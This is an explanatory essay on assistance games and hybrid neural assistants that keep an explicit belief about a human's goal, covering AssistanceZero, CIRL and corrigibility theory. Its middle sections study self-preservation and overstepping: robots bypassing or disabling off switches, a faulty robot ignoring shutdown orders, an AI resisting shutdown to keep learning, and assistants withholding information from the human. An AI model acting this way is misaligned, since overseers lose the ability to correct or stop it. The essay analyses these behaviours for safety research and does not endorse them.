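# Assistants that keep an explicit belief about the human's goal inside a neural network

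## Background: helping someone whose goal is unknown

An AI assistant often has to start helping before it knows what the person wants. In one family of designs, the assistant keeps an explicit probability distribution over the person's possible goals, updates it whenever the person acts, and uses it to plan its own actions. When there are too many possible goals to list, neural networks can update the distribution and guide the planning.

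A simple example is the house-building game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where a person and an assistant work together in a block world modelled on Minecraft. The person sees the planned house as a transparent blueprint laid over the world. The assistant sees the blocks and the person's moves, but not the blueprint. In one recorded session, the person outlined a foundation and the assistant dug out the ground inside it. In another, the person started a roof, then worked elsewhere while the assistant continued it. In a third, the assistant had built the stone walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped break the rest.

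These jobs require different amounts of knowledge about the goal. A hole inside the outline is right for almost any house with that footprint, so the assistant can dig while knowing very little. The wall is harder because the assistant has to treat one broken block as evidence about every other block in the top row.

### The assistance game

A state, written $s$, is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the building game, it includes the grid of blocks, where both players stand and what they carry. An action is anything a player can do in one step, such as moving, placing a block, breaking one or doing nothing. A reward is a number that scores each step. In the building game, placing or removing a block earns +1 if it is correct according to the blueprint and −1 if it is incorrect. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in given circumstances.

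An assistance game combines these for two players who share one reward. It has a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, another for the assistant, $A^R$ (R for robot), and a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters. The reward parameters $\theta$, or "the goal" for short, determine the shared reward. In the building game, $\theta$ is the blueprint. In a coding task, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, it could be a set of tests that the program should pass.

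At the start, an initial state and a goal $\theta$ are drawn at random from a distribution set by the designer. The human sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. At each step $t$, the two players act and both receive the reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$. The state then changes in a way that depends on the previous state and both actions. The goal stays the same throughout.

The human's policy, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, can use the goal. The assistant's policy, $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$, has only the history $h_t$, meaning every state and action up to now. The score for a pair of policies is their joint expected return:

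$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The average covers all the goals that might be drawn and everything the players and the world might do, so an assistant that builds one house perfectly and all the others badly gets a low score. For a fixed human policy, the best response is the assistant policy with the highest $J$.

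### The goal belief, with two houses

The history matters to the assistant because it carries evidence about $\theta$. The goal belief, $b_t(\theta)$, is the assistant's probability distribution over goals given everything seen so far. Bayes' rule updates it after each human action:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

This rule multiplies the old probability of each goal by the likelihood of the observed human action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The assistant's own actions cancel out because it chose them without knowing $\theta$. The physics of the world also cancels out, provided that blocks behave the same way whatever the blueprint. The likelihood comes from the human model, a policy that gives the probability of each human action in a given state under a given goal. The exact posterior is the belief obtained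 by applying the rule without approximation, using a stated prior (the starting distribution) and human model.

Suppose the person wants one of two houses with the same footprint, either a cottage with walls three blocks high or a tower with walls six blocks high. The assistant starts at 50% for each. The person then sets a pane of glass in the ground-floor wall. In a human model invented for this example, the probability of that action is 0.30 if the person wants the cottage and 0.10 if the person wants the tower. Multiplying each by the starting probability gives 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 75% for the cottage.

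The assistant could now lay a roof block on top of the third layer, which is right for the cottage and wrong for the tower. Laying the block has an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. Digging the foundation earns +1 whichever house the human wants, so the assistant digs first.

Then the person starts a staircase, which has a likelihood of 0.05 if the goal is the cottage and 0.20 if it is the tower. Multiplying each likelihood by the assistant's previous belief gives 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 for the cottage and 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 for the tower. The probability of the cottage falls to about 43%, and the expected reward of placing the roof block falls to about −0.14, so the assistant should not place it yet.

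All of this depends on the human model being accurate. If this person puts glass in cottages and towers equally often, the pane was not evidence for either, and the assistant was wrong to raise its probability to 75%, even though its arithmetic was correct.

### The assistance POMDP

So far, the example has compared rewards only one step ahead. A full plan also includes a response to each action the person might take next. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which the robot does not know the recipe. In one plan, the robot prepares meat first. If the human responds with bread, the robot adds a second slice; if with tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes; if with meat, it does nothing. Sometimes the best first move is to pause, or to take the action that makes the human's response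 most informative about the goal.

Once the designer fixes the human model, finding the best such plan is a problem for a single agent. The human becomes part of the environment, like the weather, and the goal becomes a part of the state that the assistant cannot see. Decision theorists call a problem of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and the version with a fixed human model inside it is the assistance POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The assistant observes $s$ and the human's actions, and one step has probability

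$$P(s', a^H \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

where $T$ describes how the world changes. The goal carries over unchanged.

The problem is a POMDP only if the human's policy is fixed. As Malik and colleagues point out, a person who plans around what the robot will come to believe changes her behaviour whenever the robot's plan changes. Because she is part of the robot's environment, that environment then depends on the plan that is supposed to be optimal for it.

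### Three ways to build the assistant

The most direct design computes the belief with Bayes' rule, either exactly or approximately with samples, and passes it to a planner. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), for example, the assistant infers a distribution over the human's goal and policy, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost under that distribution.

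To reduce computation, the planner uses an approximation called QMDP, which scores each action as though all uncertainty will vanish after the current step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends this approximation to two players. The paper treats it as optimistic in general, but exact when both players can independently arrive at the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, because the human's first action then reveals the goal. In other cases, the approximation gives no value to an action taken only to learn the goal, since it assumes the goal will be known at the next step anyway.

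The other extreme is the end-to-end policy, which maps history to action with no separate belief about the goal. It is normally a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers that training tunes to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants of this type with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more probable when they lead to more reward than expected. Such a network may well carry something like a belief in its internal numbers, since helping well requires one, but it has no output from which the designer can read that belief.

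The hybrid agent sits between the two. It is a neural agent with a separate, readable belief about the human's goal, which is meant to determine its actions. It relies on a network with several output heads. The body of the network turns the history into an internal list of numbers, and each head, a small final part of the network, converts this list into one kind of output. Each head has its own loss, and all the losses together train the shared body.

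AssistanceZero, the agent that Laidlaw and colleagues built for the house game, has four heads. The policy head proposes actions, the value head estimates future reward, the goal-prediction head outputs a belief about the human's goal, and the last head predicts the human's next action. A tree-search planner uses all four. The goal-prediction head replaces Bayes' rule. The designers can train it because they generate the training games and so know the human's goal in each one.

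In the first design, the belief is correct under the stated assumptions, and the planner relies on nothing else. The hybrid guarantees neither, because its belief is a learned estimate and its policy head, like its goal-prediction head, takes the history as input. The history can therefore influence actions without passing through the stated belief.

### From hidden goals to assistance games

The single-agent form of the problem came first. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which the assistant sees the world and the person's actions but not the goal. The person follows a fixed, possibly poor policy that the designer supplies or estimates from data. In one test on ordinary desktop software, a user clicked through directories towards a folder while the assistant guessed the destination and offered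 shortcuts. The assistants used approximate methods, pairing an estimate of the goal with short-sighted rules or a limited search, and still saved users a substantial amount of work.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the human as a second decision-maker who shares a reward with the robot. They identified two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, on its own. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would get coffee for itself instead of for its owner, though this is easy to fix. The deeper problem is that the standard method assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her, whereas people who know they have a learner in front of them explain and demonstrate. Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to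 teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer need not program either as an objective.

The cooking game shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two recipes, a sandwich (one meat, two bread) and a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing the meat. In the optimal joint solution that Malik and colleagues computed, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants the sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes time, but preparing meat or bread would fit both recipes, while waiting lets the robot infer the sandwich because it knows that a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. The pair makes the right recipe every time. If the human instead acts as if alone, and the robot assumes this, they fail in up to half of the games. A robot with the wrong model of the human would learn little from the idle turn.

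Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The hybrid design relies on this result, because it means that a planner can read only the state and an accurate belief without losing any information it needs.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which Shah and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2020, joined the two lines of work. According to Laidlaw and colleagues' summary of the result, finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is the same problem as solving a single-agent POMDP. A designer can therefore write down the two-player game, fix a human model, and use ordinary POMDP methods. This approach loses the mutual adjustment between teacher and learner, except for any that the fixed human model already contains.

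### Why exact solution stops at about ten goals

Updating an exact belief over ten goals is trivial: ten multiplications and a rescaling. The planning is what gets out of hand.

In the two-player version, the planner chooses a decision rule for the human, which is a table of what she would do under each possible goal. With $|A^H|$ human actions and $|\Theta|$ goals, there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ such tables, and each can be paired with any robot action. In the cooking game with two ingredients, each player has three actions (either ingredient, or nothing). Two recipes give 27 combinations at each step, four give 243, and ten would give 177,147.

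Malik and colleagues ran the standard exact method on this game. It took about 4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and with four it ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine. Their method computes the human's best reply to each robot plan directly, which avoids the tables, and it solved six recipes in about 0.3 seconds.

That removes the exponential growth in decision rules, but long tasks remain a problem because each plan must branch on every possible human action at every step. With three robot actions and three possible human replies, there are 3 one-step plans, 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans, before the algorithm discards the inferior ones. The simulated human in the house game makes around 200 block placements and removals when it builds alone.

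Exact planning is still hard in the worst case when the model of the human is fixed. Fern and colleagues proved that planning for a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic, so computer scientists expect no efficient general algorithm for it. But the proof relies on a kind of case that Fern and colleagues themselves call pathological, in which the person's actions are coin flips that reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They also showed that when the person is competent and unhelpful assistance does no harm, a simple short-sighted rule performs close to an assistant that knows the goal.

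More recently, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the two players repeat many times. They measure success against the best fixed mapping from what the human knows to a pair of actions. This is a different problem from planning hundreds of dependent steps to build one house.

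Laidlaw and colleagues describe the earlier small-scale studies as having "around ten or fewer" possible goals, so ten reflects what researchers had managed, not a mathematical threshold. Their own house game has about $10^{400}$ possible goals. At that size even the trivial part fails, because no computer can store one probability per goal.

A hybrid agent overcomes this problem by using a neural network to estimate the belief, which raises three questions. Does the agent still have the properties that made assistance games attractive, such as a reason to ask the person before guessing, when its belief is only a learned estimate? Does the design scale beyond block houses to goals that are harder to write down? Does the stated belief still control what the agent does, or has training produced a rule that earns reward without using the belief?

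## What exact goal inference promises, and on what conditions

The safety case for a hybrid agent starts from an idealised assistant that computes the exact posterior over the human's goal and uses it to plan perfectly. Advocates of assistance games expect this assistant to ask or wait when information is worth the delay, accept correction and shutdown, gain nothing by deceiving the human, and choose actions that complement hers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the three design principles behind these expectations: the assistant's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

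### Asking or waiting

In the cottage-and-tower example, the assistant's final probability for the cottage was 43%. Placing the roof block then had an expected reward of −0.14, against 0 for leaving the space empty. Suppose the assistant can instead ask the person which house she wants, and she answers truthfully. It places the block and earns +1 if she says "cottage", and leaves the space empty and earns 0 if she says "tower". The expected reward after asking is 0.43, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is smaller than that.

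Decision theorists call this gain the value of information:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid o]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

Here $o$ is the observation, which can be a spoken answer or whatever the person does next. Waiting a turn to watch her therefore counts as a way of asking. The value is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the observation and do what it would have done without it. It should ask when the value exceeds the loss from the delay.

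The human's answer to a question helps only if it depends on the goal in the way the human model describes. The reward must also penalize delay, since an assistant with no discounting and no time limit could keep asking questions forever. The planner also has to look beyond the next step, which the QMDP approximation does not do properly.

Neural networks can learn this behaviour without anyone programming it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Woodward and colleagues (2020) in which networks trained on an assistance game learned to seek information and answer questions.

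### Accepting correction and shutdown

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the shutdown problem to a single decision. A robot has a plan worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch, and act at once, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

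A rational human lets the plan proceed when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore yields $\max(U, 0)$. This is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, whatever $U$ turns out to be, so the same is true on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Suppose $U$ is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, because the human blocks the bad plan. The robot should therefore wait, even without a separate rule about off switches. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

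The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table below keeps the same two payoffs but raises the probability that the plan is good. The last column assumes that the human makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate, rather than being rational, and gives the error rate above which the robot does better by not waiting.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a rational human | Advantage of waiting over the best alternative | Error rate at which the advantage disappears |
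|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure should therefore defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of error, in which mistakes are more common when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. In their example, a car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any kind of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

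Making the robot so uncertain that it always defers makes it less useful to the human. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the spread of the robot's belief, the robot was most valuable to the human when the spread matched the true posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more options to choose from.

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the available code is legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code earns +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code earns −5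 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average. So the optimal assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person, and she is better off on average as a result.

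Always deferring is optimal again if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. When neither condition holds, giving the human more information or adding a limited channel for messages can make the optimal assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed cases of both.

Assistants in these models accept shutdown only because doing so maximises expected reward, so they stop accepting it whenever bypassing the human would yield more. A designer who wants them to accept shutdown even then has to add that separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with separate, ranked objectives for deference and for keeping the shutdown switch usable. The paper also proves that being responsive to human control doesn't guarantee that an assistant is beneficial, or vice versa.

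### Gaining nothing by deception

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, rewards responses that human raters prefer. If raters cannot see a flaw, training can reward a model for hiding it. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's goal, $\theta$, and not on anyone's approval. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this removes the incentive for deception. In the house game, the assistant gets no reward for convincing the person that a wall is finished if the blocks do not match the blueprint.

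The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not imply that the assistant will show the human everything it could. Emmons and colleagues studied what they call observation interference, where the assistant gives the human less information than it could have given with another action that has the same effect on the world. They found three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the human's goal might do this:

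- It may have private information and no direct way to pass it on, so it uses what the human gets to see as a code. This can happen even when the human plays optimally, although there is always some optimal pair of policies that does not interfere when judged as a whole.
- If the human simply picks whatever has the best immediate outcome, hiding part of the picture can make her choice reveal more about what she values. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she wants.
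- If she makes mistakes, hiding information can make the decision easier.

An invented example shows how the last of these works. A person chooses between two options, and the first is always better, by either 1 point or 9 points with equal probability. She follows the Boltzmann model, a common model of noisy choice, in which the probability of picking the better option is $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$. If the assistant shows her the true gap, she picks the worse option 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and almost never when it is 9, so she loses about 0.135 points on average. If the assistant hides the gap, she acts on the average gap of 5, picks the worse option 0.7% of the time and loses only about 0.033 points on average. An assistant that maximises her reward under this human model will therefore hide the gap.

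Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. The interference leaves her less certain but does not mislead her. This is less reassuring for a hybrid agent, since few users could describe the policy produced by combining a neural network with a tree search.

### Complementing the human's actions

An assistance game gives the human and the assistant a shared score, so the assistant earns nothing extra by doing what the human was about to do anyway. Suppose two correct blocks remain, A and B, with one step left, and the human will place A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. If the assistant places A, the expected number of correct blocks is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If it places B, the expected number is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. An autocomplete system that copies the most likely human action would choose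 A. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise criticize coding assistants that predict the user's next action without considering how to complement it.

To gain this benefit, the assistant needs to predict well what the human will do, as well as infer what she wants. The two may also need to agree on a convention. Emmons and colleagues point out that a game can have several optimal pairs of policies, because there are different ways to communicate and divide the work. If the human follows a policy from one pair and the assistant follows a policy from another, they can do badly even though each policy would be optimal with the right partner.

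### When the goal space is wrong

The shutdown argument assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when the posterior is wrong. In each round of the paper's model, a human orders the robot to take an action, and the robot can obey or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, with weights $\theta$.

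A robot that has a correct model and acts on the posterior mean of $\theta$ does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It is fully obedient only if the human is rational. If the human is less reliable, it learns which orders are mistakes and over time follows only the optimal ones.

Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong list of features. A robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have and could earn less than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

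An extreme case shows the reason. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights $\theta$ are, the middle action never scores higher than both of the others, so it is never the single best choice. A robot that acts on its estimate of $\theta$ will therefore never follow an order to take the middle action, however often the human repeats it. She may have a good reason for the order, for example that the middle action is the only quiet one, but the robot's features don't include noise.

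When the model might be wrong, another method can be safer than exact inference. Milli and colleagues compared exact inference with maximum likelihood, which picks the $\theta$ that makes the observed orders most probable and ignores the prior. Misjudging how often the human makes mistakes doesn't change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, but it can change what the exact-posterior robot does.

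The maximum-likelihood robot also follows any first order that some $\theta$ could justify, which provides a test for missing features. In the simulations, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. If it would have refused too many, it concluded that its model was wrong and kept obeying.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the reward function can make a robot ignore a shutdown order. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips the sign and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so the faulty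 robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about $\theta$ and whatever the human orders.

The error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases and then causes a loss of 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average however she plays. Adding a shutdown button does not change this, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying it would mean losing reward.

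Hard-coding the robot to obey the button helps. The human can order the safe action and press the button if the robot heads for the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the states where the button works, the expected loss returns. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, it shut down even when it was working properly. With a reward equal to what it expected to earn by carrying on, the fix worked only if avoiding the button carried a small penalty.

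The shutdown theorem does not apply here because the robot does not consider the true reward function possible. Under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. The test for missing features would not catch every error either. A robot whose model treats two different actions as one can predict the human's orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action every time.

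Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, verified module that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. A hybrid agent can include such a module, but the designer must still ensure that the agent has no reason to avoid it. *Human Control* (2023) reports that no algorithm had yet given a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

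An assistant can pursue the wrong goal even when the true goal is in its goal space. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a building task with two possible shapes. If the robot reads human actions literally and initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, it will build that shape whatever the person does next.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the assistant defers to the human because it is uncertain about the human's goal. Evidence reduces that uncertainty, so an assistant that learns well may eventually stop deferring. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, develops this into an objection to the whole approach.

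The entry describes an AI that gives equal probability to three possible goals and starts pursuing the first. When it sees its programmers approaching the off switch, it concludes that the first goal is wrong and splits its belief evenly between the other two. No single outcome is good for both. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a compromise would achieve 50% of what is possible, while the humans, who know the right goal, would achieve 70% by themselves. Shutting down then looks better than compromising. But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could, perhaps achieving 95%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

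This option does not exist in the off-switch game, because the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and noted that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide.

Arbital also considers making human behaviour uninformative, so that the AI cannot learn the goal from it. The AI then has no reason to think the humans would do better than it would, so it has no reason to defer either. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve does not help, because the AI maximises the average over the remaining goals as if that average were its fixed goal.

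Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which developed assistance games. The post's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain which colour that is, but this gives it no reason to reconsider making paperclips.

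Defenders of assistance games can reply that the paperclip AI has a bad prior. If the true goal is among the candidates and the AI learns it correctly, its refusal to defer is harmless, because it is doing what people want better than they could. If it learns the wrong goal, the prior or the human model is at fault, which is the problem Carey raised.

This diagnosis seems right, but anyone who accepts it concedes much of what critics care about. People want an off switch mainly in case the designers got the goals wrong, and a guarantee that holds only when they got them right does not cover that case. A more modest defence is that full certainty may be a long way off, and an assistant that defers until then is still useful. How long the assistant stays uncertain depends on the goal. A blueprint might become clear within one building session, whereas what someone wants from her career could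 stay uncertain for years.

### How close an efficient algorithm can get

All of these arguments are about an assistant that plays optimally, but optimal play may be too hard to compute. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) proved limits on how close an efficient algorithm can come to it. In each round of their game, the human sees a goal and acts. The assistant sees her action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see the reward. The goal can change from round to round.

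Their measure of success is assistance regret. Call a pair of rules a convention: one rule tells the human which action to take for each goal, and the other tells the assistant how to reply to each action. Assistance regret is how much less the two players earned than they would have earned by following the best single convention from the start, chosen in hindsight with every goal known. The paper uses a version that compares them with only a fraction $\alpha$ of that best total:

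$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)})$$

If the best convention would have earned 900 points and the players earned 700, their ordinary regret ($\alpha = 1$) is 200. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63, the target is about 569 points, which the players exceeded.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players whose total regret against the 63% target grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round is about $T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. If the players share a codebook in advance that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, total regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.01.

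They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction better than $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. As in the cooking game, the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. The 63% is achievable because of diminishing returns. A convention is a set of pairs, each matching a human action with a reply, and adding another useful pair helps less when the set is already good.

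These are worst-case results, so a particular game may be much easier. They also depend on favourable conditions. The human has to run her half of the algorithm, and the sequence of goals cannot depend on how the players have acted. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas the assistant in the house game sees only states and actions. The running time is polynomial in the number of goals, so the algorithm is impractical when there are $10^{400}$ goals.

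Fixing the human's policy removes the hardest part of this one-round game. For each human action, the assistant only has to choose the reply with the highest expected reward under its posterior. The resulting strategy is a best response to that policy, but a real person may behave differently.

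## Choosing the goal space and the form of the belief

The arguments for exact goal inference assume that the set of goals and the prior over them are given. Anyone who builds a hybrid agent has to supply both and decide how a neural network should express uncertainty over many goals. Laidlaw and colleagues made these choices for the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), the test environment they introduced with AssistanceZero.

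### The building game in full

The MBAG world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 locations. Each holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break the block at a location, or place a block of a chosen type there.

Laidlaw and colleagues report over 20,000 actions, but the actions just listed total only 12,107. The larger figure makes sense if it includes 11,000 "give" actions, which hand a block to another player and bring the total to 23,107. The network has outputs for these actions, but they belong to a version of the game in which players must collect their materials. In the experiments both players have unlimited blocks, which makes helping harder because the assistant can't help just by fetching blocks. Most actions are impossible at any given moment, since players have a limited reach and cannot, for example, break air. A game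 ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps.

A goal is also a grid of blocks. Houses must leave a one-block gap on every side, so they fit into 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 locations. If each location could hold any of ten block types, there would be $10^{576}$ possible grids. Laidlaw and colleagues give about $10^{400}$ without showing how they got it. Nearly all of these grids are jumbles of blocks that nobody would want, so the exact number matters much less than which grids the designer treats as likely.

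For that, Laidlaw and colleagues used houses that people had built. *CraftAssist* (2019) describes the source, a set of 2,586 houses built by crowd workers. Each worker had 30 minutes, unlimited materials, hundreds of block types and no instructions except to build a house. To fit the houses into MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues shrank those that were up to twice the permitted dimensions, which implies they left out anything larger.

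This simplifies the houses a good deal. *Scaffold Diffusion* (2025), which trains a network to generate Minecraft houses, reports 253 possible block types in the related 3D-Craft dataset. Even without the largest houses, the remaining 1,432 contain about 560 blocks on average, nearly enough to fill all 576 of MBAG's locations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses that were not used in training. In their study with real people, each of the sixteen participants built a different one of these houses.

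### The reward, and two discrepancies in the paper

The reward uses an edit distance, $d(s, \theta)$, which is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid into the goal. Each step earns the reduction in that distance:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after both players have acted. If the house is 50 actions from completion and a correct block brings it to 49, the reward is +1.

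The paper's formula has the two distances the other way round, which would make a correct block worth −1. But the next sentence gives +1 for correct actions and −1 for incorrect ones, so the printed sign is a mistake.

The paper also gives two values for the reward for putting the wrong type of block where some block belongs, such as wood where the blueprint has stone. The main text implies −1, while an appendix on training the PPO assistant gives 0. −1 is correct under the definition of edit distance, because the mistake increases the actions needed at that location from one (place stone) to two (break the wood, then place stone). A reward of 0 would be right if the distance only counted mismatched locations, because the location is wrong both before and after the mistake.

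The instructions for the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, also support a value of -1, since the folders of recorded human games have "place_wrong_reward_-1" in their names. The names don't prove that every training run used this setting, but the 0 is probably a mistake.

The difference affects when the assistant should act. Suppose it assigns an empty location a 40% chance of needing stone, a 40% chance of needing wood and a 20% chance of staying empty. If placing the wrong material carries a penalty of 1, placing stone has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the assistant should leave the location empty. If placing the wrong material carries no penalty, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, and the assistant should place stone even though it is unsure.

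Edit distance also weights every block equally. A misplaced block beside the front door adds as much to the distance as one at the back of the house, even if the person cares more about the front door. So the designer's choice of reward limits which preferences the assistant can attribute to the person, before it infers anything.

### Four ways to hold the belief

The belief in the cottage-and-tower example was a list with one probability per goal. A list can express any pattern of uncertainty, and Bayes' rule updates it exactly. A list of only the recorded houses would be feasible for MBAG, since a computer can easily store a few thousand probabilities. But a list gives zero probability to every house not on it, so an assistant with a list of the training houses could never infer a test house correctly.

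AssistanceZero instead has separate probabilities for each location. Its goal-prediction head outputs ten numbers per location, one for each block type, which makes 11,000 numbers in total. The probability of a whole house is then the product over locations:

$$\hat{p}(\theta \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{1100} \hat{p}_i(\theta_i \mid h)$$

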